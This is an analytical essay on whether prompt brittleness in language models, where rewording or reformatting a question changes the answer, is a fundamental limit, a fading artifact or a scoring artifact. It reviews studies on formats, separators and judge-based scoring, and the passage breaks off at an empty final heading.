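# Whether prompt brittleness in frontier models is a fundamental limit or a fading artifact

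## What prompt brittleness is, and what each view of it predicts

A language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text, the prompt, and writes a continuation one word or word-fragment at a time. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Their users can put one request in endless ways, and the models do not always give the same answer to all of them. Here is an exam question in a plain, a reformatted and a misspelled form:

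- Which city is the capital of Australia? A. Sydney B. Canberra C. Melbourne
- QUESTION:: which city is the capital of australia || A) Sydney || B) Canberra || C) Melbourne
- Wich city is teh captial of Austrlia? A. Sydney B. Canberra C. Melbourne

Suppose a model correctly answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers A when the same question contains a misspelling. This is *prompt brittleness*, where a change in the prompt changes the model's answer even though the task and the correct answer stay the same. Many papers call it prompt sensitivity. A fair test of it needs a *meaning-preserving change*. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable rule for these changes: the edit must leave the correct answer as it was and must not remove information that the answer depends on. The rule allows a typo if the word is still recognisable, but it doesn't allow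 deleting a "not".

The effect can be large. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. It got 46% right when the numbers were written in digits, 39% in lowercase words, 35% in uppercase words and 17% in words with alternating lowercase and capital letters. Only the drop to alternating capitals was statistically significant. A change of wording can also improve accuracy for no obvious reason. In another test, the models tested were much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt opened with a sentence that merely told them to return an answer based on an input.

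A *flip* is a question that a model answers correctly under one wording and wrongly under another. Averages hide flips. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in both the plain and the misspelled form, its score is unchanged, yet ten questions may have gone from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, found that in four models, on average 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the pairing of a particular phrasing with a particular example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for all examples, so there is usually no one "good prompt" for a tester to adopt.

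### Telling brittleness from chance

Models usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt sent twice can produce two different answers. This randomness is easy to mistake for brittleness. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 70% of runs with either the plain or the misspelled wording, so the misspelling doesn't affect its accuracy. A tester who runs each version once will still see one right and one wrong answer 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and may well count a flip.

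Testers can get around this in two ways. They can turn the randomness down so that the model takes the most likely word at every step, or they can run each wording many times and check whether answers differ more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. Repeats cost money, and many studies skip them. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they treat their figure for prompt-caused variation as an upper bound.

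### When wording ought to matter

A good model shouldn't ignore wording altogether, because people signal what they want through how they phrase it. A request for "a quick idea of" something deserves a different reply from a request to "set out" the same thing. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) argues that a prompt specifies a task and also influences which task the model infers. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, notes that an ideal model might vary a good deal across prompts because it did what each one called for.

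Brittleness also depends heavily on what the prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. Prompts with such gaps were twice as likely to do worse after a change of model or wording. In these cases, rewording changes the model's guess about what the user wants, which is different from making it misunderstand a clear question. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found something similar in six models classifying text. Full instructions gave better and less variable results than prompts that barely described the task.

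A model can also respond too little to changes in its prompt. McCoy and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models performed a task successfully even though the instructions were irrelevant or misleading. A brittleness score of zero there would mean that the model was not using the instructions. For these reasons, the cleanest evidence comes from questions with one correct answer and a prompt that states the task in full. When a prompt makes an open request for advice or an essay, we can distinguish noise from information less clearly.

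### Three views

On the *limit view*, brittleness follows from how developers train current models, and it will persist as long as they use those methods. The best argument for this view comes from McCoy and colleagues. A model that has spent most of its training predicting the next word of Internet text is "trained on language but not on ideas", so the same idea in different words is a different input and may get a different result. But they claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, and they explicitly do not argue that models cannot do the hard ones. They also leave aside *instruction tuning*, the further training in which a model learns from instructions paired with good responses.

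Three other works report that brittleness has persisted so far, but none calls it permanent. Sadrieh writes that the instability "does not vanish with scale", based on earlier studies that include Llama 2, a model family from 2023. But the thesis also proposes training methods that nearly halve the variation on individual examples in some models, which suggests that Sadrieh does not consider the problem permanent. Results from Romanou and colleagues challenge what they describe as a common assumption, that frontier models (the most capable ones at a given date) will have outgrown brittleness. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) holds that brittleness in later models "manifests in other ways", for instance through the requested output format or the tools available to the model.

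Calling brittleness "fundamental" can mean two things. The stronger claim is that every next-word predictor must be brittle, however good it gets. On the Internet, a badly spelled question probably attracts worse answers than a carefully spelled one, so a perfect predictor of Internet text ought to continue the two differently. But developers train the models in products further to give helpful and correct answers, and it takes experiments to find out how much of the predictor's behavior remains after that training. The weaker claim is that models are brittle as developers train them now, and that a different method could end it. McCoy and colleagues' reasoning supports only the weaker claim, because it depends on imperfect learning. Where only one answer fits, a model that had learned the task perfectly would give that answer even if other text sounded likelier.

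On the *fading view*, brittleness comes from limited scale, data and training, and it shrinks as these improve. Logan Kilpatrick expressed an early version when he managed developer relations at OpenAI and GPT-4 was its current model. As The Decoder reported in *Prompt engineering is "a bug, not a feature"*, he granted that a special prompt can sometimes improve performance by five percent, but he expected good results to take a tenth of the effort. Acar, in *AI Prompt Engineering Isn't the Future*, likewise expects later systems to understand ordinary language better and need less careful prompts. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) suggests more cautiously that prompt engineering "may be a transitional practice rather than a permanent one". It labels this as speculation and bases it on a single set of mathematical word problems.

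These forecasts are about prompt engineering, the craft of finding wordings that get better results, which is not quite the same subject as brittleness. Elaborate prompts could stop being worth the effort even if a typo still changed one answer in twenty. *What Survives the Next Model?* (2026) doesn't measure brittleness directly either. It examines techniques from 35 recent software engineering papers on the hypothesis that newer models make many such workarounds obsolete, comparing each technique with a single prompt to a newer model. This comparison measures how much the workaround helps, which could be not at all even if the newer model is still brittle.

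A better reason for the fading view is instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks in many phrasings. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls it counterintuitive that models trained this way should still be sensitive to phrasing. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some direct support. It compared 50 open-weight models and found less sensitivity in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. The improvement came mostly in parts of the computation that were already fairly stable, so it would be rash to assume that sensitivity will fall to zero.

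Hua and colleagues are the main proponents of the *measurement view*, which holds that much of the reported brittleness comes from how answers are scored. Automatic scoring often uses a rigid rule. If a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Australia and the rule looks for the letter B, it marks the correct answer "It's Canberra" wrong. A different prompt may change how the model phrases its answers, which changes the score even if the answers are equally correct. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is "largely" an artifact of this kind, but they do not say that a model never switches between right and wrong answers when the prompt changes.

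Each view could be partly right. Bad scoring could explain most of a gap measured in 2023, better training could have since removed part of the rest, and what remains could reflect a fundamental limit. Telling the views apart requires cases where their predictions differ, and a piece of arithmetic complicates that comparison.

### The ceiling effect

Suppose a model scores 60% on plain questions and 55% on misspelled ones, and a later model scores 98% and 96%. Measured in points lost, brittleness has fallen from 5 to 2. Measured by the relative increase in errors, it has risen from 12.5% (from 40 errors per hundred questions to 45) to 100% (from 2 to 4). Both measurements are correct, so an author can choose the one that supports the view they favour.

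This is the *ceiling effect*: a measurable difference disappears because scores are already close to 100%. It applies to flips as well. Say a model has accuracy *a* under each of two wordings, and its errors fall on unrelated questions each time, as if every rewording reshuffled them. The expected share of flips is then

2*a*(1 − *a*),

which comes to 48% at an accuracy of 60% and to 3.9% at an accuracy of 98%. The second model is as erratic as its accuracy allows, and it still flips fewer than one question in twenty-five.

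The Decoder's commentary on Kilpatrick's forecast has this problem. An elaborate prompt had raised GPT-4's score on a test of medical questions by about eight percent, to over 90%, and the article predicts that such prompts will become irrelevant once models like GPT-5 score well over 90% without them. The prompts would no doubt become irrelevant on that test, but the newer model might still be just as sensitive to wording on questions it finds hard.

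One remedy is to divide the observed flips by the number expected by chance at the same accuracy. Romanou and colleagues do something similar by reporting prompt-caused variation as a share of all variation in correctness. But ratios can be unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. On a test of 200 questions, scores of 98% and 96% mean 4 and 8 errors, and a few faulty entries in the answer key could account for the whole difference. Using harder questions is a better remedy when testers can find them.

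### Where the views part

The three views lead to different expectations on five points.

1. Does brittleness fall towards zero across generations of models, after a correction for accuracy? On the fading view it should. On the limit view the raw drops may shrink as scores rise, but the corrected figure should stay well above zero. The measurement view has an implication that is easy to overlook: if bad scoring caused the trouble, then careful scoring should find the older models fairly steady too, and there would be no great decline to observe.

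2. Do errors follow how common a text or a task is in the training data? They should if the limit view has the mechanism right, and GPT-4's trouble with alternating capitals, which hardly anyone writes, fits. Someone who holds the fading view can accept the pattern in today's models but must expect it to flatten. If scoring is to blame, rarity should matter little, and the apparent errors should cluster wherever a prompt leads models away from the answer format that the scoring rule expects.

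3. Does reasoning training remove the effect, or only move it to harder items? A *reasoning model* is one that has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Towards AI-Native Software Engineering (SE 3.0)* (2024) asserts that models such as OpenAI's o1 need no prompt engineering "by construction", and then adds that prompt engineering confuses them, which is itself a kind of sensitivity to the prompt. McCoy and colleagues expect their patterns only on tasks where a model still makes errors, so a perfect score on an easy test does not count against them. That is reasonable, but it could become an excuse that never runs out. A fair test names the harder items in advance: longer multiplications, say, with the same changes of spelling.

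4. Does training on some wordings protect against kinds of change that the training did not include? If a model learns in general that surface form is unimportant, practice with paraphrases should also help with typos. On the limit view the protection should stay close to what the model practised. Sadrieh found that the gains from two training methods, both designed to make a model treat different phrasings alike, did not carry over to data unlike the training data. The point has a practical side, since a developer can train on every published kind of typo and score well on the published tests without having solved anything wider.

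5. Does better scoring make the effect vanish? On the measurement view most of it should go once a judge who reads for meaning replaces the rigid rule. The other two views both leave room for a remainder, because a judge can rescue only those answers that were right and badly formatted. If a typo moves the model from Canberra to Sydney, the answer is wrong under any scoring.

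## Changes of separators, capitals and spacing, 2023 to 2025

Changes to separators, capitals and line breaks are among the mildest a tester can make to a prompt. Readers take "Answer:" and "ANSWER -" as the same request, so if a model does well with one and badly with the other, unclear user intent is unlikely to be the reason. The most quoted number in the debate comes from changes of this kind. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, reported that a model's accuracy could differ by up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats.

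### How the search worked

Sclar and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates prompt formats. A format is a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar varies the separators, the spacing between fields and the capitalisation of the labels. In multiple-choice questions it also varies the numbering of the options and the brackets around the numbers. The wording of the labels, the text in the slots and the order of the fields stay the same. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. Most of the formats look like something a person might type, though a few are unusual, such as those with a double colon after the label.

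The test used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks with human-written instructions. Of these, 19 were multiple-choice and 34 were text classification. Each prompt contained one or five worked examples, the same ones in the same order for every format. The models were Meta's LLaMA-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon-7B with and without instruction tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For most results, an answer counted as correct if the model gave the right option a higher probability than the other valid options. OpenAI did not expose GPT-3.5's full probabilities, so for that model the testers checked whether the written answer began with the correct one.

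Their measure of brittleness is the gap between the best and the worst format for a task:

gap = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy.

For the main comparison they drew ten random formats per task. They also ran a larger search over 320 formats, where testing every format on all 1,000 examples would have taken 320,000 runs per task. To save runs, they used Thompson sampling, a method for finding the best of many options when each trial costs something. It works like this:

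1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its accuracy, which starts out centred on the accuracy of the task's original format.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution and pick the format with the highest value.
3. Test that format on a small batch of new examples, update its distribution, and repeat.

The search runs more tests on formats that do well and soon stops testing the others. It uses half the runs to find the best format and the other half to find the worst in the same way. With 51,200 runs, this method came within one point of the true gap between the best and worst formats, while dividing the runs equally among the formats came within four.

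### The worst gap and the typical gap

The 76-point gap arose with LLaMA-2-13B, on a task that Sclar and colleagues do not name. The median gap across tasks, models and numbers of worked examples was 7.5 points, which is still large enough to change which of two models scores higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that a different format would reverse the lead by at least as much.

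Two slightly different prompt formats can produce different results, as in one example where the model reads a short passage and decides whether it concerns a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. The model was apparently LLaMA-2-7B, which Sclar and colleagues use elsewhere to illustrate this task.

| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| `passage:{text}` then, on a new line, `answer:{text}` | 4.3% |
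| `passage {text}` then, on a new line, `answer {text}` | 82.6% |

The two formats differ only by two colons. Random guessing among four categories would get about a quarter of the answers right, so 4.3% is much worse than chance. The most likely explanation is that the colons pushed the model towards a wrong category almost regardless of the passage. Removing them can't have added to the model's knowledge of stereotypes. When the testers scored written answers, what appears to be the same pair of formats scored 61.2% with colons and 33.2% without, so neither format is consistently better.

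This pair is an extreme case too. When Sclar and colleagues made single changes like this at random, 11% of them moved accuracy by five points or more. The share rose to 24% when they scored written answers.

The size of a worst-case gap also depends on how many formats the tester tries. Going from ten formats to twenty would widen the gap by at least five points on about 17% of the tasks, according to Sclar and colleagues. If a model's accuracy across formats follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the expected gap is about 3.1*s* with ten formats, 3.7*s* with twenty and 5.8*s* with 320. A tester can therefore nearly double the gap by trying more formats, without any change in the model. The 76-point figure is also the largest of several hundred gaps, one for each combination of task, model and number of examples.

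The worst case still matters, because someone who relies on a model to classify medical records needs to know that a stray colon could ruin the results. But the standard deviation is better for comparing models from different years, because it does not grow steadily with the number of formats. For LLaMA-2-7B, the median standard deviation over 30 tasks was about 4 points.

### Why the result looked like a limit

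Sclar and colleagues found that large gaps remained with a larger model, more worked examples or instruction tuning. In the 320-format search, they found a gap of 87.6 points even for LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of the open models. Since none of these usual improvements removed the sensitivity, it may come from something more basic in how the models learn.

*Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) reported similar evidence from 21 models with up to 70 billion parameters. On four classification datasets, a badly chosen format could reduce even the strongest models' accuracy to the level of random guessing. The best format for one model was often not the best for another, even within the same family, so testers couldn't solve the problem by agreeing on a single format.

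However, supporters of the fading view could also have cited the 2023 paper, which claims only that these improvements did not eliminate the sensitivity, not that they failed to reduce it. The evidence on instruction tuning came mainly from one pair of 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-3.5, the most capable model tested, had a median gap of 6.4 points over 320 formats, against 17.1 for LLaMA-2-70B. The contrast is more striking because GPT-3.5, unlike LLaMA-2-70B, was scored on its written answers, a method that generally produced larger gaps.

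Later papers have mostly cited only the maximum. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), for example, cites the swings of up to 76 points as proof that format is more than cosmetic, but leaves out the median.

### The repeat of 2025

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test on newer models. They varied the same formatting features and kept 52 of the 53 tasks, dropping one because of labelling errors. Their main comparison covered eight open models of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used ten formats per task and two worked examples per prompt.

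Sensitivity to format depends partly on how a model's answer is collected. One method picks the valid option with the highest probability. The other lets the model write its answer, as models mostly do in ordinary use, and checks for an exact match. All eight models tested were less stable when they wrote their answers. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with option probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 5.5 and 3 points. Rigid scoring may account for some of this extra instability, but it can't explain the variation that remained when the models could only choose among valid options.

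The main purpose of the study was to compare remedies:

- *Batch Calibration* measures how strongly a model leans towards each option across a whole batch of questions, and then corrects for that lean. It raised average accuracy in all eight models and significantly narrowed the gap in six.
- *Template Ensembles*, the remedy that Voronov and colleagues proposed, averages the model's probabilities over several formats. It narrowed the gap in four models but lowered accuracy, because a single bad format could spoil the average.
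- *Sensitivity-Aware Decoding* penalises answers whose probabilities change when random words replace parts of the prompt. It ranked last for the quality of its predictions, behind the ordinary prompt with no remedy.
- Further training on prompts in many formats, with a cheap method called LoRA that adjusts only a small number of added parameters, raised accuracy a lot. But it narrowed the gap in only one model and widened it in another.

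The success of Batch Calibration supports the explanation suggested above for the two colons. If a format makes a model favour one option on every question, subtracting that preference should help. But the method can do harm when one answer really is more common. When Seleznyov and colleagues changed the data so that 90% of the questions in each task had the same answer, its performance fell more than that of any other remedy.

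The training result is some evidence against the fading view, since on that view training on varied formats should make a model less sensitive to format. But this was a single pass over a small dataset, so it doesn't show what a developer could achieve by varying formats throughout a model's training.

### Two frontier models

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were among the leading models in early 2025. To save money, they used only ten of the 52 tasks, and they included two of the small models for comparison. The gaps below are averages over these ten tasks.

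| Model | Accuracy | Standard deviation across formats | Gap between best and worst format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% | 5.2 points | 16.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5% | 5.8 points | 19.0 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 1.0 points | 3.2 points |

The two larger models were much steadier, but their gaps still reached 8 to 10 points on some individual tasks. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the average gap further, to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1.

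The ceiling effect can't explain this difference. GPT-4.1 was only two points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, so it had about as much room to lose or gain points, yet its gap was a sixth as large. This is good evidence that prompt brittleness is a fading artifact.

It is not evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the same answers whatever the format. Suppose that between any two formats a share *f* of the questions flip, at random, with as many flips to right as to wrong on average. With *N* questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats is then

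√(*f* / 2*N*).

If *N* is 1,000 and one question in five flips, this comes to one point, which is the figure for GPT-4.1. Many answers could therefore have flipped without much effect on the overall score, because the changes would mostly cancel out. The result does suggest that no format was systematically much worse than the rest.

*Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) measured both accuracy and consistency in earlier OpenAI models. It tested them on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, with the same content formatted as plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. One version of GPT-4 scored 81.3% with its best format and 77.8% with its worst, yet GPT-4's responses to two formats were identical only somewhat more than half the time. GPT-3.5's responses to Markdown and JSON were identical only 16% of the time.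 Some of the differing responses may have been the same answer in other words, so these figures may understate how often the answers agreed.

That study also shows that a change of layout can, in rare cases, greatly reduce accuracy. On a set of programming problems, the same version of GPT-4 got 76.2% right with plain text prompts and 22.0% with JSON prompts. A newer version showed no significant difference between its best and worst layouts on those problems.

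A similar failure appeared in GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 characters as separators between the worked examples in MMLU prompts. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with a question mark, a wider gap than any of the smaller open models showed on MMLU. But the question mark was an extreme outlier. GPT-4o's mean score was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Stating in the prompt which character separates the examples usually helped, and raised Llama 3.1 70B's average score on a test of common sense from 52.2% to 77.8%. At least part of the problem was that the models failed to detect where one example ended and the next began.

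These results are consistent with those for GPT-4.1 if larger models perform steadily under most formats but badly under a rare few. Testing ten formats per task might easily miss those rare formats.

### From 2023 to 2025

The drop from 76 points in 2023 to 3.2 points in 2025 makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the first number is the maximum over hundreds of gaps and the second is an average over ten tasks. A fairer comparison would use the same tasks and a similar kind of model. Sclar and colleagues list the best and worst formats they found for GPT-3.5 on every task, including the ten that Seleznyov and colleagues later gave to GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5's gaps on those ten range from 1 to 27 points and average about 10.

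So the like-for-like fall is from about 10 points to 3, and even this overstates the improvement. The 2023 figure comes from a search over 320 formats, while the 2025 test seems to have used ten. Under the bell-curve assumption, a search over ten formats would have produced a gap of around 5 points for GPT-3.5. The prompts also differed. Seleznyov and colleagues told the frontier models, in capital letters, to output only the answer and to follow the format of the examples, which would prevent some of the errors that a strict scoring rule creates. The remaining improvement is modest and may or may not be due to the models.

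Newer training alone did not make small models insensitive to formatting. In 2023, the median gap for written answers was between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which came out in 2024 and were more capable than their predecessors, averaged 16.1 and 19.0 points, within that range. The tasks and averages do not match exactly, but the figures show no sign of a large decline.

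Seleznyov and colleagues conclude that scaling improves robustness. Their data are consistent with this, but they can't separate the effect of size from other differences between GPT-4.1 and an 8-billion-parameter model, such as the amount and quality of training. Comparisons within a model family isolate size better. The tasks had also been public since 2022, so the newer models may have trained on some of them, which could make them steadier on those tasks than on unfamiliar ones.

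## Scoring the same answers by rule and by judge, 2025

Hua and colleagues wanted to find out how much of the reported brittleness comes from scoring. They asked seven models the same questions in twelve prompt templates and scored the answers twice, once with the usual automatic rules and once with a *judge*, a second language model that decides whether an answer means the same as the correct one.

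Four of the models were small and open (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B), and three were light commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of the six tests were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, on school science, and GPQA Diamond, on graduate-level science. The other three required free-form answers: NarrativeQA, on stories and film scripts, MATH, on competition problems, and SimpleQA, on short factual questions.

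GPT-4o wrote the templates by paraphrasing the original prompts. One multiple-choice template ends with "Response:", another gives the answer format as "I have chosen option [choice]", and several number the options instead of lettering them. The models always output the most likely next word, so chance should explain little of the variation.

### How a rule marks a correct answer wrong

On the multiple-choice tests, the rule took the model's answer to be the option label, such as A or B, that the model gave the highest probability as its next word. This made sense for early models, which could continue a text but were poor at following an instruction to answer. But a chat model may be about to write "The answer is B", in which case its most likely next word is "The". All four option letters are then unlikely, and the most likely of them may not be B.

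In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told four small chat models to reply with a single letter, then measured how often the most probable letter differed from the one the model wrote. Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:" instead, and the two letters differed on 56.8% of questions. It scored 30.2% on MMLU by option probability and 50.8% by written answer. Mistral 7B usually began with the letter and scored about 53% either way. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found that scoring by the first word was more sensitive to the prompt's format than scoring by the written answer.

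Rules that compare written text can deny correct answers full credit. The NarrativeQA rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference is "50 years". *TinyV* (2025) lists similar cases in mathematics, such as an answer rejected only for writing ∞ instead of +∞. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule accepted only 22.2% of the answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid as the HELM test suite scored them, nearly all because of faulty grading.

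But a faulty rule does not always make a model look brittle. Suppose a rule never accepts a wrong answer and accepts a share *r* of the correct ones. A model with true accuracy *a* then gets a score of

*a* × *r*.

Suppose *a* is 90% under two templates, but *r* is 95% under one and 50% under the other. The score drops from 85.5% to 45%, although the model is equally good under both. If *r* is 80% under both, the score is 72% each time, which is too low but steady. Scoring creates false brittleness only when the share of correct answers it misses changes with the prompt.

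### What changed under the judge

The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash. It received the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, with an instruction to decide whether the two answers matched and to ignore any explanation.

The largest change was in Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. Under the rule, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the twelve templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Guessing among four options would also score 25%, so under the worst template the option probabilities seem to have carried no information about the answer. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues give the range under the judge as 0.17, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small and is probably a misprint for 0.017.) Llama 3.1 and Ministral also became much steadier under the judge, while Qwen2 was already fairly steady under the rule.

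Rankings of the models became more consistent too. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. These are the averages over all pairs of templates:

| Test | Rule, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
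| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The middle column is the fair comparison with the rule, because the rule needs option probabilities and so covered only the open models. Adding three commercial models that score well above the others makes any ranking look more stable. On GPQA Diamond, the open models' rankings under the judge still varied considerably between templates, with an average correlation of 0.50. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a correlation of 0.8, so two templates typically disagreed by more than one such swap.

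For the multiple-choice results, the rule used the probabilities of the options, while the judge read the text that the model wrote. The fall from 28 points to 0.5 therefore combines a change in how the model's answer was recorded with a change in how it was marked. Seleznyov and colleagues had found the opposite pattern in the same model, which was far steadier by option probability than in its written answers. This is probably because their prompts contained two worked examples, which make an option the natural next word, and because they required written answers to match exactly. The multiple-choice templates of Hua and colleagues contain no worked examples. Either method can give steady scores if the model's answer appears in the place that the method checks.

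This also means we can't tell from the experiment how much of Sclar and colleagues' 76-point gap came from scoring. Their prompts did contain worked examples, and Hua and colleagues did not rescore Sclar's tasks.

### Two checks on the explanation

If rigid rules cause the variation, a more flexible rule should be about as steady as a judge. MATH was scored with such a rule, which uses algebra software to check whether the expression the model marks as its final answer equals the reference, so 1 + *x* is accepted when the reference is *x* + 1. The scores were stable, with a rank correlation of 0.96 under both the rule and the judge. The worked examples in the MATH prompts may have helped by showing the models how to mark a final answer.

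*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rules for scoring mathematics answers. It found that answers the rules accepted were almost certainly correct, but that the rules rejected 14% of correct answers on average. A rule might fail to match "180 minutes" with "3 hours", for example. The rules also missed more correct answers from stronger models and on harder problems. Such a rule could therefore understate a new model's accuracy without making the model look more sensitive to prompts.

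The second check concerns older models, which should be fairly steady under careful scoring if the measurement view is right. When Hua and colleagues rescored two models from 2023 using a judge instead of a rule, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama 2 7B and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral 7B. These results match the prediction and weaken the claim that newer models solved the problem, but they hold only for average accuracy.

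### Flips that cancel out

A model can have the same average score under two templates even if many of its answers flip between right and wrong. If it scores 80 out of 100 under each, the number of flips can be anything from 0 (the same 20 errors both times) to 40 (no errors in common).

Hua and colleagues collected data that reveal some of these flips. They sampled 50 questions from each test, took one model's answers under all twelve templates, and had three students mark every answer right or wrong. The answers came from Gemma 2 for the multiple-choice tests and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. This table shows the share of questions on which all twelve templates got the same verdict, along with Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement between templates that corrects for chance:

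| Test | Same verdict under all twelve | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% | 0.79 |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% | 0.77 |
| OpenbookQA | 80% | 0.73 |
| MATH | 68% | 0.79 |
| NarrativeQA | 66% | 0.73 |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% | 0.67 |
| All six | 73% | 0.81 |

The answers to 80 of the 300 questions changed between right and wrong at least once. Human graders judged these answers, so a rigid scoring rule can't have caused the changes. Hua and colleagues still take the figures as further evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is fair for SimpleQA but hardly for GPQA Diamond, where nearly half of the questions had both right and wrong answers.

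The share of unanimous questions does exaggerate the problem in one respect, because a single odd result among twelve is enough to spoil it. Kappa allows an estimate of how often two templates disagree. For answers marked right or wrong, its definition gives

share of flips = (1 − kappa) × 2*a*(1 − *a*),

where 2*a*(1 − *a*) is the share expected if every rewording reshuffled the model's errors. On GPQA Diamond, then, the model flipped a third as often as chance would predict at its accuracy. Since 2*a*(1 − *a*) is never more than 50%, two templates disagreed on at most 16 or 17 questions in a hundred. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2 gets about 90% right, the figure is about 4 in a hundred. On all six tests the flips came to between a fifth and a third of the chance level, which is far from erratic but also far from zero.

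If the flips cancelled out, a flip rate of 4% would leave Gemma 2's average on ARC-Challenge about as steady as it was. The formula applied earlier to GPT-4.1 gives a standard deviation of about 0.4 points at that rate over the full test of 1,172 questions, compared with 0.5 under the judge's scoring.

Brittleness alone does not explain every flip in the human data. The MATH templates also changed the worked examples, which can affect how well a model solves a problem. On NarrativeQA, the graders often disagreed (kappa 0.69), so some of the apparent flips may reflect inconsistent grading. Neither problem applies to GPQA Diamond, which had the most flips. Its templates contained no worked examples, and the graders agreed closely (kappa 0.91).

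In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) found a more extreme case on Med-HALT, a test of medical knowledge. Llama 2 13B got about 35% right, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across prompts that ordered the options differently. But it changed its choice at least once on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B had almost the same accuracy and changed its choice on 31%. These counts include changes from one wrong option to another, and scoring by probability may have inflated them. Still, both models were scored the same way, and one could not tell from their average accuracy that Llama 2 changed its choice on about twice as many questions as Llama 3.

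Scoring the written answer does not remove the effect either. Wang and colleagues added typos to questions in four ways and measured the spread of each model's answers in bits, where 0 means the same answer every time. For Llama 2 7B, the spread was 0.63 by option probability and 0.40 by written answer, a reduction of roughly a third. A spread of 0.40 would result if about half of the questions had one odd answer out of four and the rest had none.

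### Limits of the models and templates

None of the seven main models was a frontier model in 2025. The commercial ones were cheap, fast versions, and the open ones had at most 9 billion parameters. Small models are supposed to be more brittle, so their steady average scores are good evidence for the measurement view. But the experiment can't show whether larger models flip less often on individual questions.

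The templates were also fairly mild. GPT-4o's paraphrases are fluent and tidy, with no typos and few strange separators. Hua and colleagues report that more than 100 templates gave similar results to twelve on ARC-Challenge, which addresses the concern that twelve were too few but not the concern that they were too similar. A paraphraser would not typically produce the question mark that more than halved GPT-4o's score in the work of Su and colleagues. A fairer estimate of the remaining brittleness would use the judge to score answers to such awkward prompts and count changes question by question, as Romanou and colleagues do when they separate the effect of the prompt from the difficulty of the question.

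### Whether the judge can be trusted

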